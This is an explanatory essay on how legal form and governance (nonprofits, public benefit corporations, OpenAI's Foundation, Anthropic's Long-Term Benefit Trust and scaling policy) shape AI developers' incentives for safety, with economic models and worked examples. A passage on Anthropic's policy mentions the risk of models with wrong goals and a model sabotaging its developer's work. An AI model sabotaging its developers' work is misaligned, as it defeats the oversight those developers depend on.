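A company's legal form is harder to replace than its safety staff, who may leave and be succeeded by people who care less. Founders can choose a form that leaves them less to gain from carelessness. OpenAI started as a nonprofit. Anthropic started as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. Founders offer both forms as reassurance to people who cannot check the work, but the forms impose different restraints and rely on different people to enforce them.

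### Why people trust sellers that cannot keep the profits

Someone who gives money to a relief charity to feed people abroad will probably never learn whether the food arrived. If the charity had owners who could keep whatever it did not spend, they would have a reason to send less food. The legal scholar Henry Hansmann argued in 1980 that this is why such organisations are usually nonprofits. A nonprofit can make a profit, but under a rule called the nondistribution constraint it may not pay that profit to the people who control it, so it has to save the money or spend it on its work.

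The same reasoning applies to paying customers who cannot easily judge what they buy. Nonprofits are common in child care and almost absent from car manufacturing. The constraint makes cheating less profitable but does not reward good work, and a nonprofit's managers can still be idle or incompetent.

The economists Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer modeled this idea in 2001. A founder sells a product at an agreed price and can then put effort E into cutting costs. This saves K(E) but lowers quality by mE, where m measures how much the cuts hurt customers. Customers may notice the lower quality, but they cannot prove it in court. For example, a nursing home might save on staff by sedating patients.

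A for-profit owner keeps every dollar saved and cuts costs until the last bit of effort saves exactly what it costs:

K′(E) = 1.

A nonprofit's founder can enjoy the savings only as perks, such as a better office or longer holidays. If a dollar of perks is worth d to the founder, with d below 1, the founder stops earlier, at

d × K′(E) = 1.

In an invented example, K(E) = 2√E and d = 0.5. The for-profit owner chooses E = 1 and the nonprofit's founder chooses E = 0.25. Customers expect this, so they will pay the nonprofit 0.75m more.

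The founder still has to decide whether the higher price is worth having to take all the profit as perks. Let R be the surplus before any cost-cutting, meaning what customers would pay for the uncut product minus the cost of making it. The founder's gain is

R − m + 1 as a for-profit, and 0.5R − 0.125m + 0.25 as a nonprofit.

The nonprofit form is better for the founder if

m > (0.5R + 0.75)/0.875.

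m has to exceed 1.43 when R is 1, and 6.57 when R is 10. If m is 3, a founder would start a nonprofit while the business was small but would want to give up nonprofit status once R passed 3.75. The cuts would hurt customers as much as before, but the founder would be giving up more money by staying a nonprofit. The promise is therefore credible only if the founder cannot convert the organisation later and collect the profits. American nonprofit hospitals do convert, although the law restricts what they may do with the money.

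### Where AI does not fit the model

In the model, cost-cutting hurts only customers, but most victims of an AI catastrophe would not be customers of the company that caused it. Suppose R is 1 and each unit of cost-cutting harms customers by 1 and everyone else by 5. The harm to customers is below the threshold of 1.43, so the founder chooses the for-profit form. Everyone else then suffers a harm of 5, compared with 1.25 under a nonprofit.

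Donors could make up the difference if they cared about those other people. Glaeser and Shleifer found that donations can weaken a nonprofit founder's incentives further, because extra perks are worth less to someone who already has many. But a donor would have to give enough to compete with the profits from advanced AI.

The value of d may also be unusually high in AI. A hospital manager can enjoy only so many holidays, but a researcher who wants to build more powerful systems may value a dollar of computing power almost as much as a dollar of salary. The nondistribution constraint restrains the desire for money much better than the desire to build such systems. If d is 0.9, the nonprofit's founder chooses E = 0.81, which is not much better than the for-profit owner's 1.

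### Reputation, motives and certificates

A for-profit company may also keep its promises to protect its reputation, a possibility Vlassopoulos added to this kind of model in 2009. In the example, let m be 2 and suppose a for-profit company promises to cut costs no more than a nonprofit would. Breaking the promise earns it an extra 0.25 this year. If customers find out, they will expect the worst from then on, and the company will lose 1.25 in every later year. If it values next year's money at 90% of this year's, those losses are worth 11.25 today, so it keeps its promise if customers have at least a 2.2% chance of finding out.

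Customers would easily meet that condition for everyday errors. But in the earlier example of a rare disaster, carelessness raised the yearly chance of disaster by only one percentage point, so a company would do better to break its promise if customers could catch it only through a disaster.

Besley and Ghatak (2017) compared organisations whose managers pursue profit, social value or both. Eldar (2026), in *The Organization of Social Enterprise*, summarises their prediction that nonprofits work best when managers care strongly about the social purpose, for-profits when they care little, and mixed organisations when they care moderately. A mixed organisation lets its managers decide how much profit to give up for the social purpose, so it has to choose them well.

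An owner's convictions can limit cost-cutting as much as the nonprofit form does. Suppose the for-profit owner in the example dislikes harming quality, so that each unit of cost-cutting feels twice as burdensome as the effort alone. The owner will then stop at E = 0.25, the same level as the nonprofit's founder. But customers cannot see this dislike, so they will not pay the owner more for it. Glaeser and Shleifer pointed out that choosing the nonprofit form can reveal it, because a founder who would have cut little anyway gives up less by making that choice. The nonprofit form can also remain in place after the founder is gone.

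Eldar disputes that nonprofits always deliver better quality. In Eldar's model, a founder values

vP + γq,

where P is earnings, v is the share of them that the founder may take, q is the quality of the organisation's good works, and γ is how much the founder cares about quality. A baker who wants to help unemployed people, for instance, could either donate to a training programme or hire and train them. By hiring them, the baker learns what each person can do and earns more as they improve, so profit and kindness both favour good training. If people's abilities vary widely and the baker cares enough about quality, the training will be equally good whether the bakery is a nonprofit or not.

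Eldar therefore suggests certifying that an organisation does business with the people it means to help, which is easier to check than the quality of the help. Fair trade labels work this way, and so does a US programme for lenders in poor areas. Between 2018 and 2023 the number of lenders certified under that programme rose by 40%, and the industry's assets tripled to more than $450 billion.

This approach would be hard to apply to catastrophic AI risk. A developer does no business with most of the people it might harm, and does not profit from their safety as the baker profits from a skilled worker. Eldar also leaves out hospitals and nursing homes, which are a closer match for AI because their customers struggle to judge the service. A certificate for AI developers would have to cover a practice that outsiders could check and a careless company would find hard to keep up.

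### Deaths in nursing homes

Nursing homes provide some of the best evidence that owners' incentives affect quality that customers cannot judge. In *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (2024), Gupta, Howell and two co-authors studied American homes bought by private equity firms, which usually buy a business with borrowed money and aim to sell it at a profit within a few years.

The homes with private equity owners took in healthier patients, so a simple comparison of death rates would have been misleading. The researchers instead used the fact that patients tend to choose a nearby home. Living close to a private-equity home makes a patient more likely to go there but should not otherwise affect the patient's health. They estimated that private equity ownership raised deaths among short-stay Medicare patients by about 11% during the stay and the 90 days after it. Nurse staffing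 and compliance with care standards fell.

Most American nursing homes already had for-profit owners, so the study mainly shows the effect of a stronger profit motive and is weaker evidence of what a nonprofit would have done. But it supports the model's central assumption that owners who gain more from cutting costs will cut more of the quality that customers cannot enforce. Families visiting these homes could hardly have detected an 11% rise in deaths, and researchers needed national insurance programme records to find it.

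### OpenAI's foundation and the people who can hold it to its mission

OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015, with Elon Musk among the main donors. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary, controlled by the nonprofit, that capped investors' returns. The first investors could receive up to 100 times their money, and the nonprofit would get anything above that.

In the model, an investor under such a cap has a d of 1 until returns reach the cap and 0 afterwards. Someone who had invested $10 million would lose nothing to the cap until their returns reached $1 billion. The cap would have sent a vast fortune to the nonprofit if OpenAI had ever made one, but until then it gave investors little reason to accept slower growth.

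OpenAI's move away from the nonprofit form fits the prediction that founders will want to abandon that form as profits rise. A simpler explanation is that training advanced models costs billions of dollars, and a nonprofit cannot sell shares to raise the money. SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026) reports that when Musk sued over the change, OpenAI's lawyers presented evidence that he had agreed in 2018 that the company would probably need a for-profit arm. The founder in Glaeser and Shleifer's model needs no outside investors, so the model cannot separate the temptation of higher profits from the need to raise money.

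In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised again. The subsidiary became a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and no cap on returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and received a stake of about 26%, then worth $130 billion. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who could have challenged the plan, let it go ahead on conditions. The Foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors. On questions of safety and security, the directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release.

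On paper, these terms are stronger than those of an ordinary public benefit corporation, whose directors may weigh safety against profit. The terms leave enforcement to the attorneys general and the Foundation.

The attorneys general can go to court and demand documents, and they have no shares to protect. But they oversee thousands of charities and do not test AI models. They can learn whether the Safety and Security Committee exists and meets much more easily than whether it asked hard questions about a particular model.

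The Foundation is closer to the work, and its directors can ask executives for information at any time. But when the reorganisation took effect, nearly all of them also sat on the company's board, so they were largely supervising themselves. The Foundation also has money at stake. A delay that lowered OpenAI's value by 2% would have cost it about $2.6 billion of its original $130 billion stake. The nondistribution constraint still prevents directors from pocketing that money, but it would have paid for a great deal of charity. A legal right to overrule executives may also be hard to use. The nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and soon had to take him back.

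### Musk's lawsuit

Donors usually cannot sue a charity for neglecting its purpose, but Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, arguing that it had betrayed its charitable mission. The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits* reports that he sought $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and the reversal of the 2025 reorganisation. In May 2026 a jury of nine decided unanimously, in less than two hours, that he had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it immediately. Musk said he would appeal.

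The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had broken its promise. The law allowed three years for a claim of breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Musk said he had not understood the full extent of the change until 2023, and according to SFist, he told the court that suspecting someone might steal your car is different from having it stolen. OpenAI said that someone so close to its early workings should have known much sooner.

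Whatever the merits of his case, anyone trying to enforce a mission from outside faces this difficulty. An organisation can move away from its purpose through many small decisions, most of them private. A donor who sues at the first suspicion will have little evidence, but waiting for more may mean missing the deadline. Few donors could afford such a case, and the donor who did sue owned a rival AI company.

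### What a public benefit corporation promises

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation since 2021. This form has no nondistribution constraint, so the company can pay its shareholders as much as it likes. They gain as much from cutting costs as the shareholders of any other company, which means d stays at 1 in the model.

The public benefit corporation form lets directors accept lower profits. In La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis illustrated this with Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk's offer was so high that the directors' duties to shareholders required them to sell, even if they thought he was the wrong owner for a public forum. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered the public as well. Anthropic's directors can likewise delay a dangerous model without having to show that the delay will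 be profitable.

They can also decide not to delay it. Under Delaware law, the public cannot sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its purpose. Only shareholders can, and they need to own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 therefore made it much easier to qualify. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) valued the company at $1.4 trillion just before the listing, so a 2% stake would have been worth $28 billion.

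Such a lawsuit would still be hard to win. Courts defer to directors who are well informed and have no personal interest in a decision, and the experts in La Nación's report said Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. The law requires the company to report to shareholders on that benefit every two years but does not require an outside check of the report. Shareholders also have little to gain from making a company less profitable.

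Anthropic's new investors seem to have shown little interest in the promise. Todd Underwood, a former engineering leader at the company, took many calls from investment managers before the listing, and The Irish Times reports that few asked about its governance. That is one person's experience, but it suggests that Anthropic cannot count on investors to pay more for its caution, the way customers do in Glaeser and Shleifer's model.

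### Anthropic's trust after the listing

In 2023 Anthropic added a second safeguard, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no Anthropic stock and elect a majority of the board. The founders gained their own safeguard just before the listing. According to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), the first draft of Anthropic's investor filing left control with the Trust, and a later draft added a special share for the seven co-founders. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describe the resulting five classes of stock.

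| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders | 49.9% on most matters | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% on most matters | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| E | Other employees | Limited matters | No |
| N | Partners such as Amazon and Google; Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

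The Trust's majority is less secure than the table suggests. It chooses three of the seven directors on its own, and the founders' votes effectively decide three more. According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the Trust nominates the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control. A listed company would normally need independent directors on that committee, but KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is using an exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on it. If the Trust and the founders disagreed about a release, a director both had accepted could cast the deciding vote.

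Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, told The Irish Times that the changes had "watered down" the Trust's authority without fundamentally altering how the company is run.

The Trust has also been slow to use the power it has. Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, writes that it gained a majority on the board on 14 April 2026 and lost it on 22 May, when a director resigned. The seat was still empty in early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). Under the rules at the time, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, could break a tied board vote.

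Like OpenAI's Foundation, the Trust depends on others for information. Before the listing, Anthropic had to notify the Trust in advance of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive, and can influence a release only through the directors they choose. Two of the directors make up the board's safety and risk committee: Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

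By the time of the filing, the trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. A fifth seat was empty. The trustees know a lot about institutions and risk, but none is known for research on controlling advanced AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. If executives told the trustees that a model was safe, the trustees would need other specialists to find the weak points in the argument.

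### Who could overrule the Trust

Dissolving the Trust requires the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority vote of the shareholders with voting rights, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that in a dispute over whether to delay a model for more tests, founders and employees could ally against the trustees and neutralise their power.

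Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion of its stock, or about $44 million each on average. A delay that lowered the share price by 2% would cost the average employee about $875,000 and each co-founder, who has more than $20 billion, at least $400 million. The trustees would lose nothing, which is the best reason to give them the decision about whether to delay.

The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their stock, which should weaken their interest in the share price. In the model, a founder who valued a dollar given to charity half as much as a dollar kept would have a d of 0.6, because 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. The founder would then cut costs to 0.36, nearly as little as the nonprofit's founder in the first example. A pledge can therefore partly substitute for the nondistribution constraint, if the founder honors it. But the founders chose the pledge themselves,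 and they decide which causes receive the money.

There is a reasonable case for giving the founders 50.1% of the votes, because it stops investors who care only about profit from replacing cautious directors. Besley and Ghatak's theory would support the arrangement if the founders care about safety as much as they say. But Glenn Davis of the Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds, told The Irish Times that "ultimately the founders are accountable to themselves". Outsiders would have to take the founders' motives on trust.

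The founders' share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders remaining in their joint company. According to KSL, directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, so new shareholders could not quickly replace the directors whom shareholders elect. The Trust would keep its single share, which has no expiry date, and would probably become the most powerful body in the company. Its trustees choose their own successors. When loops examined the structure in October, the agreement governing the Trust was not public, and the Trust had no duty to publish anything about its work.

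## How an organisation's mission drifts

Mission drift happens when what an organisation does gradually moves away from its stated mission. It can happen even if the charter, trustees and stated purpose stay the same, and nobody has to decide to abandon the mission. Shareholders can sell to a less scrupulous owner, staff and suppliers can resist decisions that would cost them money, and growth can fill a company with people who joined for other reasons.

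### Shareholders who sell

Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, explain how a company can lose its scruples even if most of its owners have them. In their model, people care about doing right only when they feel responsible for the outcome. In one of their examples, a company can earn $100 cleanly, or $150 while causing $60 of pollution. A shareholder who gives harm to others a weight of λ, between 0 and 1, votes for the clean method if

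100 > 150 − 60λ, or λ > 5/6.

If every shareholder cared this much, they would all vote for the clean method, under Hart and Zingales's assumption that people vote as if their own vote will decide the result.

A takeover bid works differently. Suppose the company is worth $100 while it stays clean. A bidder who cares only about money offers $110 for it and announces that, if the bid succeeds, anyone who refused will have to accept a price equivalent to $105. Small shareholders then do better by selling, because they avoid the lower price if the bid succeeds and can buy their shares back for less than they were paid if it fails. The bidder switches to the dirty method and makes $40.

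The shareholders' consciences do little to stop this. Suppose that causing the harm would feel as bad to one of them as losing $50, but there is only one chance in a thousand that their shares will decide whether the bid succeeds. They would then weigh the harm as if it were a loss of five cents, so they will sell for a gain of one dollar. Directors who expect such a bid may adopt the dirty method themselves to keep their jobs. Hart and Zingales call this "amoral drift". A bidder who wanted to clean up a dirty company would lose money, because they would have to pay $150 for a business that would then be worth $100.

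ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, points out that the result holds for shareholders who judge an action by its consequences. A shareholder who instead asked what would happen if everyone sold would have a reason not to sell.

Hart and Zingales also say that such takeovers are now rare in the United States. Court decisions have made it hard to pay reluctant shareholders much less than those who sell willingly, and companies' defences now effectively force a bidder to win a vote. Hart and Zingales think some drift continues because many directors and fund managers believe, wrongly in their view, that the law requires them to maximise the share price. A hostile bidder could not take over Anthropic while its founders held a majority of the votes and stayed united, but people other than shareholders also gain when its shares rise.

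### Staff and suppliers who own shares

The Harvard Law Review's *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025) argues that OpenAI and Anthropic protected their missions against the wrong people. Both limited the power of ordinary shareholders but gave large financial stakes to employees and technology suppliers, whom the article calls "superstakeholders". A company can carry on when a shareholder who disagrees with the board sells, but it may not survive if most of its engineers leave or its supplier of computing power withdraws.

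OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. The board did not answer to shareholders, and one of its members later said the aim had been to make OpenAI better able to achieve its mission. Nearly all of the employees threatened to quit, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, promised jobs to any who left. Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's computing power, and Altman had once told an interviewer that losing access to Microsoft's servers would effectively paralyse the company.

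Outside investors were pulling out of the planned purchase of employees' shares and considering valuing those shares at zero. Microsoft, whose share price had fallen when the news broke, played a central part in the negotiations to bring Altman back. The board reinstated him within days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left. Their replacements came mostly from senior posts in government and technology. In February 2024, employees could sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier.

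An invented example shows how a board can have the right to dismiss a chief executive and be unable to use it. Suppose the directors rate the company's value to its mission at 40 out of 100 under the current chief executive, 60 under a new one, and 10 if the staff leave. If p is the chance of a walkout, they should go ahead only if

60(1 − p) + 10p > 40,

which means only if p is below 40%. Employees who can make a walkout look likelier than that can keep an executive whom the board would rather replace.

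The episode is strong evidence that staff and Microsoft could overrule the board. It is weaker evidence that the mission drifted, because the employees may have had motives besides money. The Harvard article calls its account speculation and says outsiders may never fully understand what happened.

Paying people more in cash and less in shares would reduce the problem, but young companies rarely have enough cash, and banks are reluctant to lend to them. The article considers giving employees more shares if the company meets safety goals. However, shares that employees receive after three years would do little to discourage work that becomes dangerous only after ten years. Someone would also have to measure safety.

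Another proposal is a cheap loan that turns into shares if the company abandons its mission. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company worth $100 billion owes $1 billion on such a loan, which would convert into 10% of its shares. The shareholders' stake is worth $99 billion. If they abandon the mission, they keep only 90% of the company, so they gain only if its value rises by more than 10%. The loan would discourage a sudden change, but a lender would struggle to prove in court that a series of small decisions amounted to abandoning the mission. The main doubt raised in the article is whether enough investors would buy such loans.

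Anthropic also has to consider its investors and its employees. Amazon and Google have few voting rights, but Anthropic has to listen to them because they provide the computing power it needs. If enough employees care about the mission, they could use their power to defend it instead of the share price.

### Growth that changes who works there

Hiring can reduce that number without changing anyone's mind. Suppose 80 of a company's first 100 employees share its mission, but only 30% of the people it recruits later do. If nobody leaves, three doublings have these effects:

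| Employees | Employees who share the mission | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 80% |
| 200 | 110 | 55% |
| 400 | 170 | 42.5% |
| 800 | 290 | 36% |

The number of people who share the mission has more than tripled, so the company may have a larger and better safety team than ever. But those people have gone from a large majority of staff to about a third. For them to remain a bare majority after three doublings in headcount, about 46% of recruits would have needed to share the mission.

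The drift is worse if interviewers tend to choose people like themselves. Suppose the proportion of recruits who share the mission is always half the proportion among existing staff. The proportion among all staff then falls to 60%, 45% and 34%, and with further growth it keeps falling towards zero instead of levelling off at 30%.

The effect is smaller than headcount suggests if the early employees still run the company, as Anthropic's founders do. A cautious company may also put off applicants who think the dangers are imaginary, though fewer of them if it pays as well as its rivals. Outsiders cannot tell how many of Anthropic's employees joined for its mission.

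### Drift among lenders to the poor

There was a similar argument about money and mission in microfinance, the business of making small loans to poor people. Compartamos, a Mexican lender, began as a nonprofit in 1990 and later became a commercial company. In 2007 its owners sold about 30% of it on the stock market for roughly $450 million. The original investment had been about $6 million. Its borrowers, mostly women, paid interest of more than 80% a year. Muhammad Yunus, who won the Nobel Peace Prize for his work on microcredit, accused it of becoming the kind of moneylender that microcredit was supposed to replace. Its defenders replied that high profits would attract capital for many more loans, and that much of the money from the sale went to nonprofits and a public development institution.

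Compartamos had charged high rates for years, so its flotation drew attention to profits it was already making. The flotation is therefore poor evidence that selling shares to the public causes drift, though it does suggest that a lender can become very profitable long before outsiders object.

In 2010, the economists Roy Mersland and Reidar Øystein Strøm looked for drift across the industry, using 11 years of data on lenders in many countries. Lenders that were abandoning the poor should have been making larger loans, because richer customers borrow more. Average loan size had not risen, and neither had the proportion of loans made to people in towns or to individuals instead of groups. But larger loans were associated with higher average profits and higher costs. Commercial pressure may therefore cause some lenders to drift without changing the industry average, particularly if others cut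 their costs.

Compartamos also shows that whether an organisation appears to have drifted depends on what researchers measure. Its loans were still small, so a researcher who looked only at loan size could have missed the interest rates that angered Yunus. AI safety has no measure as simple as loan size or interest rates, so people who suspect an AI developer of drift often compare its past promises with its current ones.

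### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), the first version of its rules for handling catastrophic risks, required stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Levels, as models' abilities became more dangerous. Anthropic committed to pausing training or delaying releases whenever its ability to build models outpaced its ability to meet the required level. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic described this commitment as perhaps the policy's most notable feature and said that it was adopting the policy unilaterally.

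Anthropic also promised in 2023 to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It reserved the right to loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state was building AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. This exception did not cover ordinary competition. In a footnote about the danger of a "race to the bottom", Anthropic wrote that other companies' dangerous models would not make its own acceptable.

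The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from October 2024, changed the policy in a footnote, and the wording remained in a footnote in *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk. It would have to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the US government to act.

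The third version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 24 February 2026 and made rivals' behaviour central to the policy.

| | September 2023 | May 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If safeguards fall behind | Pause training or delay release | Use equally strong temporary measures, or stop | Delay only in specified situations that depend on rivals |
| If rivals are careless | Loosen the rules only in an extreme emergency | May lower the safeguards | May proceed, with published reasons |
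| Strictest future safeguards | Required, mostly undefined | Required, partly undefined | Recommended for the whole industry |

Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it must match their precautions. Neither promise applies if even one equally advanced competitor is careless.

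Anthropic replaced the old commitment with a public list of safety goals, which it calls "not hard commitments", and a Risk Report every three to six months. The reports cover some models that the company uses only internally, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. If the company's case for proceeding depends heavily on the risks that other developers already impose, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards.

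### The company's reasons and its critics

When Anthropic (2026) announced the change, it said the old policy had partly worked. The need to comply had pushed it to develop better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and within months OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar policies. But it also said that tests could not show clearly whether a model had passed a threshold, that governments had done less than it hoped, and that one company might not be able to achieve some of the strictest safeguards alone. It cited a report from the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting models from the most capable state hackers was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

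Anthropic's main argument was that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. Hart and Zingales had raised the same problem about a clean firm that would lose customers to a dirty rival, and left open whether the clean firm may do harm that others would do anyway. Anthropic's answer was close to no in 2023 but closer to yes by 2026, provided that the company explained itself.

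Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), disliked the revision at first but came to see it more favourably. Writing for GovAI, a research organisation, they saw three options if Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place. It could pause and fall behind, keep its promise but use the footnote to escape it, or drop the promise openly. They preferred the last, because the footnote would have given Anthropic a reason to argue that it was adding little risk even when it was adding a lot. The old thresholds similarly discouraged the company from announcing that a model had crossed one, since doing so could force it to take expensive precautions or stop.

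Williams and Freund still worried that dropping the promise made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would weaken their own policies without publishing more in return. They thought Anthropic could have promised minimum staffing or spending for its safety goals. Anthropic still sets those goals and judges its own progress.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), credited Anthropic with admitting the change in advance but argued that it had broken promises that people had relied on. The post quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. One of them, Evan Hubinger, had told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". After the revision, Hubinger said he had been describing where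 the lines were, not promising that they would never move. Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and agreed with dropping it, but said Anthropic should still answer for breaking its word.

Another Anthropic employee, Sam Bowman, replied that the company had misjudged how governments and rivals would behave, and that the new commitments included more that outsiders could verify. Both sides may be right, since a company can be right to change a promise and still deserve less trust when it makes another.

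### Was it drift?

A company should sometimes change its rules when it learns something, so a weaker promise doesn't prove that its mission has drifted. The change is easier to justify if the reasons for it were new, if the company acted before the old rule began to hurt its business, if it has also tightened rules that limit its business, and if outsiders can tell whether it follows the new rule.

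Only some of Anthropic's reasons were new. It had learned from experience that its thresholds were ambiguous, and governments had responded more slowly than it had hoped. But it had already anticipated competition in the 2023 footnote and rejected it as an excuse. Anthropic also says in the 2026 policy that the situation it fears, in which careful developers pause while careless ones continue, "has not yet arisen".

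The timing is also mixed evidence. Anthropic changed the policy before any model had forced it to pause, which counts in its favour. However, according to its log of changes, by 10 February 2026 Anthropic was finding it increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to argue in writing that the risks from models with the wrong goals were acceptably low. The new policy removed that threshold two weeks later. Anthropic had already published a report on the danger that its latest model might sabotage its work, so it had not simply avoided the question.

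Earlier changes were similar. In 2024, Anthropic admitted finishing one set of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and extended the interval to six months, saying the shorter one had led to rushed work. In May 2025, the month it began applying its third level of safeguards, it excluded more kinds of malicious insider from that level's security standard. It argued that the dangers in question were more likely to come from users getting round a model's protections than from theft. Each explanation is reasonable, but a drifting company would also make small changes with reasonable explanations.

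Anthropic has also made its rules stricter, mostly on disclosure. Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and has had to approve the reviewers. By July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4. These changes could matter, but publishing a report costs much less than stopping work. The 2023 promise to keep enough money for a pause does not appear among the governance commitments in the 2025 version or in version 3.0. Its absence is one of the more worrying changes, because a company that expected to pause would need the money.

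Anthropic's new policy is easier to check in some ways. Anyone can notice a missing Risk Report, whereas under the old policy Anthropic decided whether a model had crossed the line that required a pause. But whether Anthropic has to delay now depends on its own judgement of whether it has a significant lead and whether its rivals are careful enough.

The revision is therefore modest evidence of drift. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company whose priorities had shifted would have made this change nine times in ten, and one whose priorities had not shifted would have made it six times in ten after the same disappointments. Someone who was 50% confident that the company had drifted should then become 60% confident. Anthropic's later conduct is also relevant, because in September 2026 it called for limits on the whole industry, as Williams and Freund had said its own reasoning required.

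A costly pause would be much stronger evidence that the mission still restrained Anthropic. Mowshowitz promised to admit publicly that he had been wrong if the company paused for an extended period at real cost. Anthropic's six-week training delay later that year is inconclusive, because the company said it was unrelated to any safety incident.

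## Public signs of safety effort and how far they can be trusted

A costly pause is more persuasive than a published policy because a careless company would find it harder to copy. Economists have worked out when a visible act, or a company's silence, is good evidence of something hidden.

### Acts that a careless developer would not copy

Michael Spence set out the main idea in 1973 with a model of the job market. Employers cannot see how able applicants are, but able people find it easier to earn a degree. If the degree is hard enough, only able people will think it worth earning. Employers can then treat it as a sign of ability, even if the course taught nothing useful.

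Let B be what an AI developer gains when outsiders believe it is careful, and let C be the cost of some visible act. The act separates careful developers from careless ones if

C(careful) ≤ B ≤ C(careless).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that B is $100 million. A polished safety report costs careful and careless developers alike $1 million, so both publish one and outsiders learn nothing. A $90 million advertising campaign also costs both the same, so it is no more informative. Now suppose a developer can admit inspectors for a month at a cost of $20 million, but will lose $300 million of business if they find serious neglect. They find it 5% of the time at a careful developer and 50% of the time at a careless one. The inspection then costs the careful developer $35 million on average and the careless one $170 million, which is more than B, so only the careful one agrees to it.

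Spence's model is about hidden characteristics, such as ability. An act is evidence of hidden effort only if the effort itself makes the act easier. Admitting inspectors meets this condition, because a developer that has done its tests has less to fear from them. A speech about the dangers of AI doesn't, because a chief executive can give it just as easily after skipping the tests.

In practice, few signs completely separate careful developers from careless ones. If 90% of careful developers and 80% of careless ones publish a safety policy, seeing a policy multiplies the odds that a developer is careful by only 1.125.

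### Silence about facts that a company could prove

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed why a company may find it hard to withhold facts it can prove. Suppose that five developers monitor 100%, 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% of their training runs, and that each can prove its figure at no cost. If all five say nothing, outsiders will assume that each monitors the average, 60%. The best two gain by publishing. The average among the other three is 40%, so the developer with 60% publishes too, and then the one with 40% does so for the same reason. Only the worst developer is still silent, so outsiders can infer its figure.

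This reasoning fails if nobody can prove the figures. Every developer can then claim 100%, and outsiders have no reason to believe any of them or to think worse of one that makes no claim. Outsiders could in principle check how many runs a developer monitors, but they could hardly check how much effort its testers put into searching for dangers.

Silence is also weaker evidence of a bad result if the developer may not have measured at all. Suppose that half of all developers have never measured how well their monitoring works, that the true figures are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and that outsiders cannot tell who has measured. A developer that knows its figure is below about 41% can then stay silent and be mistaken for one that never checked. This also gives developers a reason not to look for bad results.

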